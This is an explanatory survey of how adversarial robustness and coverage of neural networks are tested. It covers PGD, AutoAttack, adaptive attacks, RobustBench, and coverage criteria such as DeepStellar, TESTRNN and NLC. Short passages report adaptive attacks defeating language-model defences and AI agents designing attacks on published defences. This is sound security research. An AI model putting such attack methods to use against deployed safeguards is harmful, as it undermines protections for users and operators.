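Raising the limit on perturbation size can never raise the true robust accuracy, and should normally lower it, because any change within 8/255 is also within 16/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained against a ten-step PGD attack scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Measured accuracy that stays flat as the limit grows suggests that the attack is failing.

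An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else. Accuracy must then fall to zero for any model that doesn't give every image the same label. If such a model still classifies some images correctly, the attack is faulty.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to interpret. If accuracy is lower after 1,000 steps than after 100, the search had not finished at 100 steps and the accuracy measured there was too high. If extra steps make no difference, the search may have converged or may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD levelled off short of the best available result at every step size they tried. A plateau is suspicious when it is close to the clean accuracy.

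Query attacks provide another check on gradient attacks. An attacker who has the gradient can ignore it, so white-box access can't make the best possible attack weaker. If a query attack finds more failures than a gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed some. On the network whose accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.00% when the loss changed, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, enough to expose the problem without the new loss. A small gap can also occur on a robust network. The gradient search missed some failures on Mądry and colleagues' digit network, leaving a two-point gap, but the network was robust within its limit.

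A model can seem robust because the attack code or the comparison is flawed. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets as sources of false confidence. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions so testers can pick one that works.

### Attacks designed for the defence

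Even a good fixed set of attacks is a limited test, because designers know what is in it. They can build a defence that stops only those attacks, perhaps without realising it. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the defence works and changes the search to suit.

MeanSparse takes an already robust network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported record results under AutoAttack on three image datasets, but RobustBench now lists lower figures for it on all three.

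| Images | Network before the addition | Reported with MeanSparse | RobustBench figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

For the two CIFAR sets, RobustBench attributes the lower figures to a version of PGD that replaces the operation MeanSparse adds with a smooth one when computing the gradient. On all three sets, the network with MeanSparse now scores slightly below the one without it. The networks are still among the most robust on the leaderboard, but there is no sign that MeanSparse is the reason.

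Accuracy fell much further for another defence, k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence left 0.16%. AutoAttack exposed most of the problem, but its 18.50% still greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

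Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers broke ten defences in a single paper in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. In total, later analysis showed that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective, and gradient masking was the most common reason for the mistaken claims that they worked. Some designers had already run their own adaptive attacks, so a paper that reports an adaptive attack may still describe an ineffective defence. It helps to check whether the attack targets the part of the defence that is meant to counter adversarial inputs.

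Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. The developer generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial inputs only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Defences for language models have repeated the pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a few defences, especially those that restrict the system around the model, still gave protection against adaptive attacks.

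### The state of RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time and are hard to compare, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its common test and restricts entry to certain models. Their gradients must generally not be zero, and they must give the same output for the same input and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences outside these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, except for some with provable guarantees. RobustBench also accepts outside evaluations that find a lower accuracy, as it did for MeanSparse.

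In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its developers had trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. An ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. The best accuracy under attack was 42.66% on CIFAR-100 at the same limit, and 59.68% on ImageNet at 4/255.

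Models have improved substantially on the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but even the best on the list fails on about a quarter of images under changes that most people would barely notice. The list is also ageing. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024.

The scores are also weak evidence of how models handle other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested three of the robust networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. These networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, while an ordinary network scored 74.4%. Adversarial training helps on average across a wider set of corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case, but a model's RobustBench rank is no substitute for testing it on the changes it will encounter in use.

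### AI agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can design these attacks, using 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

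The agent in the first version, from March 2025, worked in four stages, an order that also makes sense for a human tester. It had to run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and then extend this to a full PGD attack. With the best model of the time, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. The single step is a useful check because differentiable code can still return a worthless gradient. In one case, the agent got past an operation that had no gradient by inventing one that returned the sum of the pixels.

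The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single model it names, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences. The gap between the agents' results on published defences and on exercises suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty.

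These figures are for 2025 models and probably far understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Adaptive attacks are becoming cheap enough for testers to expect them as routine. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

### Testing by stated properties

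Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient, and some tasks have no reliable labels. In these cases, testers can use what software engineers call metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way whose effect on the right answer is known, run the model on both versions, and check whether the two answers relate as they should.

NOMOS, a framework from 2023, turns such statements into automatic tests. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, by Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, describes it and a faster successor from 2025 called LAZ. In one of the paper's examples, a model that approves a loan applicant with a salary of 50,000 should still approve the same applicant with 55,000. This can be tested without knowing whether the applicant deserves the loan.

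To use NOMOS, the user specifies conditions on the inputs, the calls to the model and the relation that should hold between the outputs. NOMOS then generates random inputs, makes the calls and reports violations. It needs only query access and doesn't depend on the model's architecture. Isychev and colleagues ran 32 such specifications on models for tabular data, images, speech, text and simulated control tasks.

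Testing some properties takes many calls to the model. In a simulated moon landing, a controller that starts higher has more time and should land at least as often. Because the simulation is partly random, one test plays ten games from each starting height. LAZ saves calls by stopping a test once its result is certain. Suppose the controller has won six games from the lower start and two from the higher one, with three games left from the higher start. It can win at most five from there, so the test has already failed. LAZ found as many violations as NOMOS and ran a median of 33% more tests per second.

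A model can pass a property test and still be useless. For example, a model that approves every loan never violates the salary rule, so testers need to report accuracy alongside property results wherever they have labels. Property tests that use random inputs also rarely find failures that an attacker would have to search for. When a model returns scores, a tester could replace the random generator with a query attack that looks for violations. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) instead guides random changes by keeping inputs that produce new internal values in the network, which requires a measure of coverage.

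## Coverage criteria, from single neurons to recurrent networks

A coverage score depends on what the tester chooses to count. Testers of ordinary software often count the lines of code that run, but this is little use for a neural network because almost every input runs all of them. In most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the units that each compute one number from the outputs of the previous layer. *DeepXplore* proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines.

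### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold t on at least one input x in the suite T:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of all neurons in the network. Take a toy network of four ReLU neurons, in which A and B form the first layer and pass their outputs to C and D. On the training data, each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10. Three test inputs produce these outputs:

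| Test input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0, the first input activates A, C and D, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. The other two inputs change the outputs a lot but activate no new neurons, so coverage stays at 75%.

Pei and colleagues used the count to guide a search for test inputs. Their tool follows gradients to find an input that activates a neuron that earlier inputs had not activated and makes several models trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as a partial oracle, because when two classifiers give different labels, at least one is wrong.

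A finer count comes from Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*. For k-multisection coverage, they divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections and count the sections that the suite reaches:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

With k = 5, each section in the toy network is 2 units wide and there are 20 sections in all.

| Inputs run so far | Neuron coverage | 5-section coverage |
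|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 75% | 4/20 = 20% |
| 1 and 2 | 3/4 = 75% | 7/20 = 35% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3/4 = 75% | 9/20 = 45% |

The new count registers differences that neuron coverage misses, but it can compare only test suites, not individual tests. An input that stays inside the training ranges reaches exactly one section per neuron, so almost every individual test gets the same score, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out. Definitions of the criterion also vary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron only when the suite has reached all its sections, and by that rule the toy suite scores 0% instead of 45%.

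Two further criteria concern values outside the training range:

NBC(T) = (neurons that went above their range + neurons that went below it) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = (neurons that went above their range) / |N|

The first is neuron boundary coverage and the second is strong neuron activation coverage. In the toy network, only C leaves its range, reaching 13 on the third input, so boundary coverage is 1/8 and strong activation coverage is 1/4. A ReLU can't output a negative number, so one whose training minimum was 0 can never go below its range. Boundary coverage for this network therefore can't exceed 50%.

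Ma and colleagues also define top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer at least once.

To see whether the criteria respond to failures, they added adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images and measured coverage again. On a network with 148 neurons, images from one attack raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. But adding 10,000 images from another attack, by Carlini and Wagner, left it at 13.5%, so adversarial images don't necessarily increase coverage.

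### Pairs of neurons and distance from the training data

All these criteria consider neurons one at a time, apart from the ranking within a layer. Engineers of safety-critical software often use a stricter rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is near and the speed is high. MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which only the obstacle condition changes and the braking decision changes with it, and another such pair for the speed.

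*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) adapted the rule by treating the neurons of one layer as conditions and each neuron of the next layer as a decision. In the simplest variant, a suite covers the pair (A, C) if it contains two inputs between which A and C each switch on or off and B does not. The toy suite covers none of its four pairs, because A stays on and B stays off for all three inputs. The work required grows quickly with layer size. Two adjacent layers of 200 neurons have 40,000 pairs, and each pair needs two inputs between which none of the other 199 neurons in the first layer switch.

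Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object to thresholds and sections altogether. A neuron's output is a continuous quantity, and a yes-or-no count throws away how far one input's activations are from another's. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. One version estimates the density of training activations around the input and takes the negative logarithm, so that rare activations score high. The other uses distances between activations:

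surprise(x) = dist(x, x_a) / dist(x_a, x_b)

Here x_a is the nearest training input with the label that the model gives x, and x_b is the training input nearest to x_a with a different label. If x is 2 away from x_a, and x_a is 4 away from x_b, the surprise is 0.5. A score above 1 means that x is further from x_a than x_a is from the other class. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester divides a range of scores into sections and counts how many contain a score from the test suite.

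Other researchers have counted combinations of neurons in a layer or paths through connected neurons (reviewed in *Themis*, 2024).

### What a neuron count misses in a sequence

The networks described so far are feed-forward, meaning an input passes through the layers once. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. At each step, it combines the new element with a state kept from the previous step.

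The most widely used recurrent design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its cell keeps a long-term memory c and produces an output h, which also serves as its short-term memory. Both are lists of numbers. Three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, control the flow at each step t:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · (new content)

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f sets how much old memory to keep, the input gate i how much new content to add, and the output gate o how much of the memory to pass on. The cell computes the gates and the new content from the current element x_t and the previous output h_{t−1}. If one memory entry is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is −1, the entry becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.43.

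Suppose one entry of h takes the values 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 over the four words of one sentence, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 over another. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron coverage is the same for both, since it records only that the entry exceeded the threshold at some point. The network may have responded to an early word in the first sentence before the response faded, and responded only at the end of the second. These behaviours differ, but testing the second sentence after the first does not raise the score.

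Ma and colleagues suggested unrolling a recurrent network, which means treating each time step as a separate layer of a feed-forward network. The early and late values then belong to different neurons. But the unrolled network has one copy of the cell for each word in the input sentence, so the list of conditions changes with the sentence's length. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason why coverage of an unrolled network is problematic.

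Full coverage by this count can also be trivially easy to reach. In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) treated each cell at each time step as one neuron. Their language model had two layers and ten steps, and therefore only 20 neurons, so at most four inputs reached 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.5. They proposed two replacements that need no training data. Hidden state coverage is the share of entries in the hidden state vectors, h, that have been the largest in their vector during testing. Cell state coverage divides the possible values of tanh(c), where c is the cell state, into five sections and measures the share of entries that fall in each. Both use values from inside the recurrent cell, but neither records how those values change from one step to the next.

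### DeepStellar's states and transitions

One way to bring order back is to follow the network's state as it moves. In the successor to their first tool, Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, turn a recurrent network into a simplified map of states and the moves between them:

1. Run the training data and record the network's state after every step.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each state to k numbers.
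3. Divide each of the k axes into m equal intervals, which produces a grid of m^k cells. Each cell that the training data visit is an abstract state.
4. Record every move from one abstract state to the next as a transition, with its frequency.

For an LSTM that reads MNIST digits, dividing each of three axes into ten intervals gave 1,000 cells. The training images reached 632 of them and produced 6,186 different transitions.

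Basic state coverage is the share of these 632 states that the test suite also visits, and basic transition coverage is the equivalent share of the 6,186 transitions. Weighted versions give more credit for the states or transitions that were common in training. A boundary version counts cells outside the visited region, up to n cells away. Transition coverage captures order, though only from one step to the next. For example, an input that moves through states P, Q, R visits the same states as one that moves through P, R, Q, but it makes different transitions.

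The score depends heavily on how fine the grid is. In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues started from 100 recordings to test a speech recogniser. Those recordings covered 26.1% of abstract states with ten intervals per axis and 5.5% with a hundred.

Du and colleagues ran their search for six hours on each of two digit models, an LSTM and a related design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The search started from 100 images and kept altered images that raised coverage.

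| Guide for the search | LSTM: transition coverage | LSTM: distinct adversarial samples | GRU: distinct adversarial samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 53% | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Transition coverage | 96% | 41,614 | 35,228 |
| None (random) | 74% | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| Neuron coverage of the unrolled network | 26% | 300 | 244 |

Guiding the search by states or transitions clearly beat guiding it by neurons. The advantage of state guidance over random testing was about 39-fold on the LSTM but only 3.5-fold on the GRU, so its advantage on another model is hard to predict. The search with the highest transition coverage found only about half as many failures as the search guided by states.

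### TESTRNN's three criteria

DeepStellar builds its grid from the state alone, without the gates that control it. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes TESTRNN, a tool that works directly with the parts of the LSTM cell. The following definitions and results are from the paper's 2021 revision.

TESTRNN first reduces each time step to a few numbers. Let R_t be the average value of the forget gate, which indicates how much memory the cell is keeping. Let K_t⁺ and K_t⁻ be the sums of the positive and negative entries of the output h_t. The total K_t = |K_t⁺ + K_t⁻| summarises the short-term memory. The tool then applies a rescaling N to R_t, and to the change in the output from one step to the next, so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values on the training data.

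Boundary coverage has conditions for unusually high or low values at each step:

N(R_t) ≥ α_max or N(R_t) ≤ α_min

Huang and colleagues used only the upper condition in their experiments, with α_max = 0.8. An input meets this condition at step t if the cell keeps nearly as much memory at that step as it ever did in training.

Step-wise coverage has conditions for sudden changes:

N(ΔK_t) ≥ α, where ΔK_t = |K_t⁺ − K_{t−1}⁺| + |K_t⁻ − K_{t−1}⁻|

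The positive and negative sums are separate so that opposite changes don't cancel. If the positive sum rises by 3 and the negative sum falls by 3, the total stays the same but ΔK_t is 6. The threshold α was 0.6. In a model that classified film reviews, the words "like", "horrible" and "fun" produced larger changes than "movie", "really" and "had".

The digit model reads an image as a sequence of 28 rows of pixels. Huang and colleagues tested only rows 4 to 24 because the others are usually blank. Boundary and step-wise coverage therefore have 21 conditions each.

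Temporal coverage is the criterion that deals with longer stretches of time. It treats the values of K_t as a curve and turns the curve into a short word, using a standard method called symbolic aggregate approximation. Suppose that K_t takes these values over ten steps:

1, 3, 8, 10, 5, 7, 2, 2, 6, 4

The tool divides the curve into w equal segments and averages each one. With w = 5, the averages are 2, 9, 6, 2 and 5. It then expresses each average as a number of standard deviations from the training mean. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, this gives −1, 1.33, 0.33, −1 and 0. Finally, it replaces each number with a letter, using a for values below −0.43, b for values between −0.43 and 0.43, and c for values above 0.43. These cut-offs divide a normal distribution into three equally likely parts. The resulting word is acbab.

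Three letters in five positions make 3⁵ = 243 possible words, and temporal coverage is the share of them that the suite has produced. A curve that rises and then falls gives a different word from one that falls and then rises, so the criterion records order over the whole stretch, but only coarsely. On the digit model, each letter stands for about four rows, and reordering the values within a segment leaves the word unchanged. Ten segments would record order more finely, but the suite would then have 59,049 possible words to cover.

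### The mutation loop and its oracle

TESTRNN creates new tests by altering old ones:

1. Start with a suite of seed inputs from the training data.
2. Choose an input from the suite, giving priority to those that are close to meeting a new condition or that have already caused errors.
3. Alter it slightly, add the result to the suite, and record which seed it came from.
4. If the new input is close enough to its seed but gets a different label, save it as an adversarial sample.
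5. Repeat until coverage reaches the target.

The alterations depend on the type of data. For images and video, the tool adds random noise. For text, it replaces a word with a synonym, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. For molecules, it replaces the string of characters that describes a molecule with a different string that describes the same molecule.

When random changes stop raising coverage, the tool switches to targeted mutation, a genetic algorithm. It picks a condition that no test has met and starts from the test that comes closest to meeting it. It then makes random variants, keeps the closest few and repeats. For boundary coverage, the distance to the goal is α_max − N(R_t). For temporal coverage, it is the total amount by which the segment averages miss the ranges of the desired letters. Turning acbab into bbcca in the example above means closing gaps of 0.57, 0.90,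 0.10, 1.43 and 0.43, a total distance of 3.43. The search requires access to the model's internal values but not to gradients.

Targeting the conditions in this way is a change of policy. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), who first described the tool in *testRNN*, did not use the criteria as targets, to avoid "gaming against criteria". If a search targets particular conditions, a high score shows that it can meet them, but is weaker evidence that the test suite is thorough in other ways.

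Step 4 uses the usual partial oracle of adversarial testing. An input is "close enough" to the seed if it lies inside a norm ball, meaning within a straight-line distance r of the seed. For reviews, r is instead roughly the share of words changed, which Huang and colleagues set at 5%. They state that the alterations preserve meaning, but a random deletion can remove the word "not". For molecules they set no limit, since the altered string always describes the same molecule. For digits, they list a radius of 0.01 but report average changes of 1.18 and 1.50 for the adversarial samples, and they don't explain the difference in scale. This makes the digit counts hard to compare with results from attacks at a stated limit.

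### TESTRNN's results on adversarial inputs

Huang and colleagues tried the criteria on a backdoored model and also looked for adversarial samples in four LSTM models. Each figure below is an average over five runs, given first for random mutation and then for targeted mutation.

| Model | Tests | Adversarial samples | Seeds that yielded one | Boundary coverage | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage |
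|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 | 0.57 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 | 0.84 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Videos | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.31 → 0.66 |

On the digit model, targeted mutation raised boundary coverage from 0.57 to 1.00, but there were only 21 conditions, so it covered about nine more. It produced 18 more adversarial samples in 10,000 tests, an increase of only 8%. The increase in seeds with at least one adversarial sample, from 18 to 32, is better evidence for the method. However, the targeted samples were further from their seeds on average, which may account for some of the gain.

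The recurrent criteria measure something that neuron coverage misses. A test suite for the digit model that reached 100% neuron coverage covered only 10% of the boundary conditions, none of the step-wise conditions and 10% of the temporal patterns. However, part of this gap is due to the small size of the suites. Huang and colleagues used minimal suites, in which removing any test would lower neuron coverage. Each test produces one temporal pattern, so covering all 243 patterns takes at least 243 tests. Comparing suites of equal size would be more informative.

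Another experiment avoids this problem by using 5,000 tests throughout. When all the seeds were images of the same digit, neuron coverage was 93%, boundary coverage 10% and temporal coverage 38%. With seeds from ten classes, these rose to 100%, 95% and 79%. Neuron coverage was thus close to its maximum even when the suite was clearly not thorough, while coverage under the recurrent criteria was much lower. The finer neuron criteria also left more room for improvement, with k-multisection coverage rising from 65% to 88%.

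### Comparison with DeepStellar and gradient attacks

Huang and colleagues also ran TESTRNN and DeepStellar on the digit model, with 100 seeds and 100,000 tests each. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial samples when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. TESTRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with targeted mutation. Since random mutation alone beat both versions of DeepStellar, most of TESTRNN's lead seems to come from how it alters images rather than from its criteria.

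TESTRNN's suite covered 78% of DeepStellar's states and 64% of its transitions, while DeepStellar's suites met at most 24% of the conditions of any TESTRNN criterion. Huang and colleagues conclude that their TESTRNN criteria are more demanding. But targeted mutation, which raised all three TESTRNN scores to 1.00, left DeepStellar's state coverage at 78% and raised transition coverage only from 63% to 64%. One would expect this if the search met the conditions it targeted without exploring much else.

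They also suggest that some of DeepStellar's conditions may be impossible to meet, because 100,000 tests did not reach full coverage. Du and colleagues' six-hour runs on their own digit LSTM reached 98% state coverage and 96% transition coverage, so few of the conditions for that model can have been impossible to meet.

Against gradient attacks, Huang and colleagues claim greater diversity instead of greater speed. An attack follows the gradient, so its adversarial samples tend to lie in one direction from the seed. They measured this with the average cosine between the changes:

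Diversity = −(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ − x₀, xⱼ − x₀)

Here x₀ is the seed and x₁ to xₙ are the adversarial samples. The score is −1 if all the changes point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out.

| Seed | TESTRNN | DeepStellar | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.277 | −0.468 | −0.598 |
| 2 | −0.289 | −0.438 | −0.556 |

TESTRNN's samples were the most spread out, and their average distance from the seed was about half that of the attack's samples. But the comparison used only two seeds, and the measure of spread favours noise. Independent random changes to 784 pixels are nearly at right angles to one another, so a tool that adds noise should score well even without coverage guidance. Huang and colleagues don't give the score for random mutation alone. Changes in different directions in pixel space may also expose the same fault in the model.

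A tester who mainly wants to find failures should probably use gradients. Guo and colleagues use a search that follows gradients and deliberately disturbs the relation between the LSTM's memory and its output. On a digit model, they report a rate of adversarial samples 52.65% to 66.45% higher than testRNN's. Gradient attacks can make text hard to understand, however, as Huang and colleagues show with a film review in which the attack replaced words.

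### Which criteria carry over to other architectures

These studies date from 2017 to 2021. Most language models are now transformers, which process the positions of a text in parallel instead of carrying a memory from word to word as an LSTM does. Some of the criteria apply to transformers unchanged, but others must be redefined.

| Criterion | Needs training data | What the architecture must have |
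|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | An agreed list of neurons |
| k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | Yes | An agreed list of neurons |
| MC/DC variants | No | Ordered layers of neurons that switch on and off |
| Surprise adequacy | Yes | A layer whose activations the tester can compare |
| DeepStellar's criteria | Yes | A state that passes from step to step |
| TESTRNN's boundary coverage, as tested | Yes | A forget gate |
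| TESTRNN's temporal coverage | Yes | A number for each step of a sequence |

A neuron coverage score depends on what counts as a neuron. In a convolutional network, each filter produces a map of values, one for each position in the image. Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for the image classifier VGG-16, which is consistent with counting each map as one neuron. Counting every position separately would give more than 13 million neurons and a different score for the same test suite.

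DeepStellar's criteria transfer easily between recurrent designs, and Du and colleagues used the same definitions for the LSTM and the GRU. A transformer has no equivalent state or forget gate, so a tester would have to choose other internal values to track. Temporal coverage is more flexible because its curve can come from any quantity with a value at each position, but the tester must still justify the choice of quantity.

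Every criterion in the table requires white-box access, at least to read the model's internal values. The neuron-based criteria apply only to neural networks, not to other models such as decision trees. Two coverage percentages are comparable only if the testers used the same neurons, thresholds, sections and training data, so a figure such as "95% coverage" means very little without these settings.

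## Whether coverage scores predict failures

A high score for plain neuron coverage is weak evidence that few failures remain in a model, because the score can be very easy to reach. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, needed only two images to reach 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a small network for MNIST digits, because most images activated its neurons. After reaching full coverage, they could still find many inputs on which similar networks disagreed.

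Coverage scores depend heavily on the output above which a neuron counts as active. Sekhon and Fleming set this threshold at 0. Pei and colleagues set it at 0.75 and found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks. A higher threshold leaves more room for the score to rise, but the extra coverage is useful to a tester only if it comes with more failures.

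### Early studies of coverage and robustness

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested whether coverage correlates with robustness or with finding failures. They mostly studied image classifiers that are small by present standards, so their results are dated, though later work has reproduced some of them.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which gave them 100 networks, including the originals. For each network, they measured the coverage of a standard test set and estimated robustness. One estimate, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an input that can fool the network.

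They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

τ is 1 if the network with higher coverage is more robust in every pair of networks, and −1 if it is less robust in every pair. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 64% of pairs. The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10. After retraining, larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness.

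Dong and colleagues ran the same images on many networks, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two suites will find more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a question closer to the tester's in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They added a reward for neuron coverage to PGD, the standard gradient attack, to produce suites with higher coverage. These suites found fewer failures, their images looked less natural, and the network's predictions were spread less evenly across the classes.

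*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Shenao Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that searches for inputs that raise coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises the results as showing that DeepHunter was less effective than PGD. Retraining on DeepHunter's inputs did not improve the models in step with coverage.

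*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests a reason for such results. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible internal values into small regions, and adversarial inputs occur throughout those regions, so reaching a new region doesn't bring a tester closer to finding a failure. Tools that reported many failures at high coverage probably found them because they searched for adversarial inputs. The TESTRNN results on digits fit this explanation, since the number of adversarial samples was only slightly higher when every boundary condition was met.

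### NLC and how neurons vary together

The older criteria may have counted the wrong things. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) lists eight requirements for a better criterion. For example, the criterion should use the continuous outputs of neurons instead of thresholds, account for how neurons in a layer vary together, be fast to update, and have no settings for the user to choose.

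Their criterion, called neural coverage or NLC, is built on covariance. The covariance of two neurons is the average, over the test suite, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. For a layer l with m neurons, the score is the average size of all the covariances:

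NLC_l = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a suite of two tests produces outputs of (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each variance is 1 and the covariance is 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding two tests with outputs (0, 2) and (2, 0) gives the suite all four combinations of low and high, but it lowers the covariance to 0 and the score to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Yuan and colleagues knew that new tests could lower the score, so their tool updates it only when it rises. In this example, the tool would ignore both new tests.

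The evaluation of NLC used test suites whose order of diversity seemed obvious. One contained the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the others contained copies of just 100 of those images with random noise added. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data on one network, ResNet50.

| Test suite | 100-section neuron coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 8.52% | 1.03 |
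| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 28.37% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 26.96% | 0.05 |

The older criterion gave both sets of noisy copies higher scores than the real images, while NLC ranked the suites in the expected order. NLC also rose more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. For adversarial images made with PGD, it rose by 22.9, compared with 1.0 for ordinary images.

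As a control, Yuan and colleagues then gave 1,000 images adversarial-style changes that left the network's answers the same. With one attack's changes, these images raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points, although 10,000 ordinary test images had not raised it at all. NLC rose by only 0.13. Boundary coverage was therefore responding to the changes themselves, whether or not the network made a mistake.

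### The case against NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had proposed surprise adequacy, one of the competing measures that NLC outperformed, but the paper's main objections are easy to check.

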